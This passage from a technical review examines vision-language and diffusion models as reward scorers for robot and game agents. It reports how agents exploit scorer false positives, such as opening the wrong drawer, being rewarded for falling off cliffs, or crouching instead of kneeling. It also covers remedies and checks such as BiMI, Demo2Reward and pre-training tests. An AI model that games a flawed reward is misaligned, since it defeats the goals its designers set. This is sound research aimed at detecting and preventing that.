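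One remedy is to subtract the score for a shorter prompt, such as "a dog", so that the noun cancels out. This works only if the model responds to the remaining words. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar subtraction with Robometer, the model trained to estimate robot progress. A robot had to open the middle drawer of a chest. They subtracted the score for an instruction naming the upper drawer from the score for the correct instruction. The difference still ranked attempts that opened the upper drawer above successful ones.

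*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give contradictory rewards to the same robot recording when someone paraphrases the instruction.

### What the camera can't show

A camera image doesn't record depth, so if a gripper is directly between the camera and a door handle, closing its fingers around the handle looks much the same as closing them on air a few centimetres in front of it. TADPoLe makes the difference even harder to see because it compresses the frame and then adds noise that hides fine detail. The force the gripper applies may not be visible at all.

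A model can also misread pictures that contain enough information to judge an attempt. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, although the robot had not clearly put it down. The model gave only 2 to another attempt, in which the robot did open a drawer. The paper describes such mistakes as easy for humans to catch, so the pictures evidently showed enough, and extra cameras wouldn't necessarily have helped.

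When the view really is the problem, the usual remedy is to add more cameras. Luo and colleagues suggest this for TADPoLe as future work, and TeViR already uses three. If the program averages the scores from three cameras, a false grasp that looks correct from only one camera keeps a third of its undeserved reward. If it takes the lowest score, the grasp has to look correct from every camera, but a correct grasp loses reward whenever the arm blocks one of them. Each extra view also adds an encoder pass and two noise predictions per step.

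A camera does not measure force from any angle. Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Task Success is not Enough*, point out that depth maps give more direct information about distances and collisions, and that sound and the robot's own sensors can give more information about contact. An ordinary image generator takes none of these as input.

*Action- and Language-Conditioned Video Assessment for Embodied Control* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) gives the scorer the agent's actions as well as its pictures, because a failed attempt can end with the same final picture as a successful one. A vision-language model first receives the frames and the list of commands, and describes what changed from one frame to the next. It then reads this description and the instruction, without the pictures, and gives a score from 0 (no progress) to 3 (complete). In simulated homes, this judge almost never mistook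 a failure for a success, and agents trained with its scores did better than agents trained with scores based on image or video similarity. The evidence covers only these household tasks, where commands are discrete and easy to list. A humanoid's 21 joint values per step would be much harder to describe in words.

### What the prompt takes for granted

A user who types "hand a pair of scissors to a person" probably doesn't think to add that the points should face away. To study such omissions, Guan and colleagues collected 175 videos of 51 household tasks. Most show a person using a grabber tool that resembles a robot gripper. They grouped the videos into 114 test cases, each containing a satisfactory video and others that reach the goal in an undesirable way. In one example, a robot opens a cabinet so forcefully that it might damage the hinge.

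They then asked GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model in January 2024, to criticise the behaviour in up to 30 frames of each video. It found 69 per cent of the faults that people had marked, but only 62 per cent of its criticisms were valid. It also criticised 94 per cent of the satisfactory videos, so an agent trying to satisfy it could seldom tell when it had finished.

GPT-4V had trouble mainly with seeing what happened in the videos, rather than with knowing what people object to. When people told it which of the events it mentioned had not occurred, the share of its criticisms that were valid rose to 98 per cent, but the share of faults it found fell to 63 per cent. GPT-4 identified the problem in 110 of 114 flawed videos when it read a written account of each instead of watching it. Vision-language models have improved a great deal since then, so these error rates are out of date,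 but having a second model look for unstated faults still makes sense.

A diffusion model can't list faults in words, so its user would have to put every condition in the prompt, for example "opening a door without knocking over the vase". The "do not" tests on contrastive models suggest that a scorer might miss the word "without" and reward the agent for knocking over the vase. Whether generators make the same mistake is an open question, so it would be worth testing such a prompt on pictures of both outcomes before relying on it.

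A picture of the goal or a demonstration can also convey what words omit. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note in their survey of progress rewards that pictures and demonstrations capture physical details that are hard to describe, but that someone has to produce them and the resulting rewards can be sensitive to the camera angle and the appearance of objects. The programmer can also add penalties for particular side effects, as NIL does for sliding feet, but only for side effects that somebody has thought of.

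### Rewards for falling off a cliff

A scorer that is usually right can still give high scores to some wrong behaviour, and these false positives matter more during training than in a test on fixed recordings. A rare mistake has little effect on the result of a fixed test, but an agent that comes across one during training can repeat the wrongly rewarded behaviour in every episode.

Huang, Liu and colleagues measured the damage in three games: *Montezuma's Revenge*, the grid world Minigrid, and Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The games themselves gave only sparse rewards. A written walkthrough divided each task into instructions, and a scorer added reward when the agent seemed to follow the current one. The scorer was either Pixl2R, which used the current frame, or ELLM-, which used changes over the course of the attempt. For comparison, the researchers trained agents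 with DEIR, which adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations and ignores the instructions. Higher scores in the table are better.

| Reward added to the game's own | *Montezuma* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR (exploration) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
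| Pixl2R with BiMI, and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

On average, agents with Pixl2R scored 49 per cent below those with the exploration reward, and agents with ELLM- scored 41 per cent below. Both did worse than agents with no added reward, although the difference for ELLM- in *Montezuma* was tiny. In that game, where the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, the scorer rewarded the agent across large parts of the screen, even for falling off cliffs.

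Huang, Liu and colleagues argue that false positives do more harm than false negatives, which are missed successes. To test this, they built two artificial scorers that knew the correct answers. One failed to reward some of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at some wrong places. The false positives hurt the agent's performance more. However, the second scorer made more mistakes, because the researchers removed rewards from a share of the subgoals but added them to the same share of the whole map, which has far more places than subgoals. They also acknowledge that their tasks, with very sparse rewards and long sequences of steps, may exaggerate the harm.

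BiMI, their remedy, makes the scorer stingier. It pays out only if the score passes a high threshold, and only once per instruction. The payment is

1 − f

where f is how often, in the previous round of training, the scorer reported that the instruction had been fulfilled. If it reports "climb the ladder" as fulfilled 30 per cent of the time, it is probably too easily satisfied, and the payment falls to 0.7. At 2 per cent, the payment is 0.98. BiMI tripled Pixl2R's result on Minigrid, and together with the exploration reward it gave the best result on *Montezuma*. On Crafter, though, every version with a visual scorer did worse than exploration alone.

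BiMI would be awkward to use for kneeling. Its threshold comes from recordings known to be correct, which a user without demonstrations doesn't have, and a reward given only once doesn't train an agent to hold a pose.

### Rewriting the instruction

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, found false positives in a much newer model, Qwen3-VL. They trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with the model's judgement of success as the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the arm never completed the task. The model often reported success when the arm had only picked up the object.

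Their method, Demo2Reward, keeps the model frozen and rewrites its instruction before training starts. A second vision-language model sees a demonstration and some of the scorer's mistakes, and proposes new wording. The program keeps the new wording if it improves

true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate

on the demonstrations, so avoiding false positives counts a hundred times as much as recognising success. The new instructions describe what objects look like and list visible conditions for success. One of them calls a blue stick red, apparently because the stick looks that way to the model when the gripper is near it.

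In a task where the robot had to move a can, the new instruction reduced false positives from 26.1 per cent to zero, but it also reduced the share of successes that the model recognised from 100 to 68.8 per cent. These figures come from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting, and all the failures in them are unfinished stretches of expert behaviour, with none of the strange attempts that a beginner produces. Training is therefore the better test. The new instructions raised success in training by up to 40 per cent on four Meta-World tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward did about as well as a hand-written success check.

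TADPoLe's users could rewrite prompts in the same way, because a generator's score is easy to compute for a recording, but they would need demonstrations.

### When success and mistakes rise together

Gumbsch and colleagues' agent failed completely, so anyone who measured its success would have noticed. Luo, Xu and colleagues found a failure that is easier to miss. In their drawer task, they took a policy that already had some skill and trained it further with one of several rewards. They counted successes and "wrong-object failures", in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one. The table gives both as percentages of attempts. The real robot ran policies from the simulation without further training.

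| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer on altered frames | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

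Robometer made the robot more successful, but it increased wrong-drawer failures by even more. The completion signal increased success without this side effect, so the increase in these failures came from Robometer's reward, not from the extra training.

Robometer had looked reliable beforehand. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure from the initial policy's attempts 85 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer attempts. The overall figure was higher because little happened in most failed attempts, which made them easy to recognise.

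Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards a policy but penalises it for moving away from its initial behaviour:

new share of an outcome ∝ old share × average of exp(r / β)

Here r is the reward for an attempt, and a larger β means a stronger penalty for change. Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. If we give every attempt its group's average score and set β to 0.5, the formula raises successes from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. The measured values were 27 and 25 per cent. A mistake can become more common even if it scores lower than success, as long as it scores higher than the behaviour it replaces.

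This suggests a check before training:

1. Run the initial policy and label each attempt as a success, a particular kind of mistake, or another failure.
2. Score the attempts with the proposed reward.
3. Reject the reward if the mistake scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace.

The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. One task was to stack a red cube that had a decoy beside it. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so it could stack the decoy instead of the target. The researchers predicted trouble in one of three arrangements, where training with Robometer raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. Wrong stacks disappeared in the other two.

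Their repair also worked. After each attempt, the program copies the simulation, moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, then renders the frames again and scores the new ones. The robot gains nothing by opening the wrong drawer further, because the new frames show that drawer in its starting position. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

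### Would a generator make the same mistakes?

None of these three studies tested a diffusion model. The argument about competing outcomes should still apply to some extent, because it depends only on the scores, not on how a model computes them. Generators may well confuse similar objects too. Jeong and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion models for pictures with one object to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. Of 400 pictures, 19 passed their human checks for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 113 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. A model can score an arrangement more accurately than it draws it, but these results give little reason to trust a score for "opening the middle drawer".

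There is less evidence from generators themselves. VIPER's likelihood reward favoured robot arms that stayed still, and TADPoLe's score may have kept agents from closing a window, but nobody has examined which frames produced those agents' rewards.

The check before training would also catch fewer mistakes with TADPoLe, because it can find only those that the initial policy already makes. Luo, Xu and colleagues' robot could already open drawers, while TADPoLe's humanoid starts with no skills. Its first attempts would probably include neither kneeling nor a convincing imitation of it, so someone would have to repeat the check during training.

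### Does looking natural prevent cheating?

A reward for natural movement could discourage some tricks, such as shuffling sideways in response to "a person walking". It would not stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer, because the robot can do that as smoothly as it can open the right one.

TADPoLe's naturalness term also does little to penalise odd movement, because an oddity that is equally hard to predict with and without the prompt cancels out. Its video model, AnimateDiff, is unreliable at detecting physical impossibilities. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it favoured the possible clip more often than the impossible one in only one of 12 scenarios, a flowing river. With sliding blocks, it got 65 per cent of the comparisons wrong. TADPoLe's formula might do better, but there is no evidence yet that it would penalise a foot sliding across the floor.

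A stronger preference for what looks natural would have its own drawback, because the generator can only learn what is common in its training pictures. The prompt "a person kneeling" doesn't specify one knee or two, and TADPoLe's humanoid progressed from all fours to one knee. This may be because people usually kneel that way in photographs, or because the pose was easiest for that body. Either way, a user who wanted both knees on the ground would get the wrong pose despite the high score.

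The bias could be more of a hindrance for robots. In the Dream2Flow experiments, a humanoid rewarded only for the movement of a door learned to pull it with the space between its fingers and palm. Few people in internet videos open doors that way, so a reward for resembling those videos might have discouraged a technique that worked.

### How to check what an agent has learned

People can judge behaviour for which no formula exists, as participants did in the TADPoLe study. But asking them whether a video matches a given prompt encourages them to say yes. A stricter test would hide which method produced each video and ask participants to describe what they see before showing them the prompt. It should also use a different camera angle from the one used for the reward, because a grasp that only looks real from that angle may fool people too.

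A vision-language model could do some of this checking if it isn't the model that supplied the reward. When Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4V pairs of one satisfactory video and one flawed one, it preferred the satisfactory video in 96 per cent of them. When both videos were good or both were flawed, it always invented a difference, so a tester should include such pairs to see how often the checking model does this.

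Measurements from the simulator are harder to exploit. Luo, Xu and colleagues counted a success when the middle drawer was open by at least 54 millimetres, and a wrong-object failure when the task failed and the upper drawer had opened by more than 20 millimetres. They also measured the share of all attempts, successful or not, that opened the upper drawer. That share rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 with the completion signal. The success rate alone would not have shown when the robot opened both drawers.

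For kneeling, a similar check might require a low torso and at least one knee on the ground. This resembles the hand-written reward that the generator was meant to replace, but it can be much cruder because it only has to give a yes or no at the end, not guide the agent from any position. The check must not be used in training or to choose settings, unlike the walking return, which helped to set TADPoLe's weights.

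Researchers can also plot the score against a ground-truth measure during training, as Luo and colleagues did for walking. Such a graph would reveal a failure like the one with the nut, where the reward rose while success stayed at zero, but not the one with the drawers, where Robometer's average score and the success rate both increased. Zhang, Wu and colleagues note that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully.

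Comparing the two measures only among high-scoring attempts late in training would be more informative, because that is where an agent is most likely to be exploiting a mistake in the reward. If no ground truth exists, the user can watch those attempts. If a humanoid told to kneel is crouching in its best-scoring frames, it has not learned to kneel, and more training with the same reward will probably produce more crouching.
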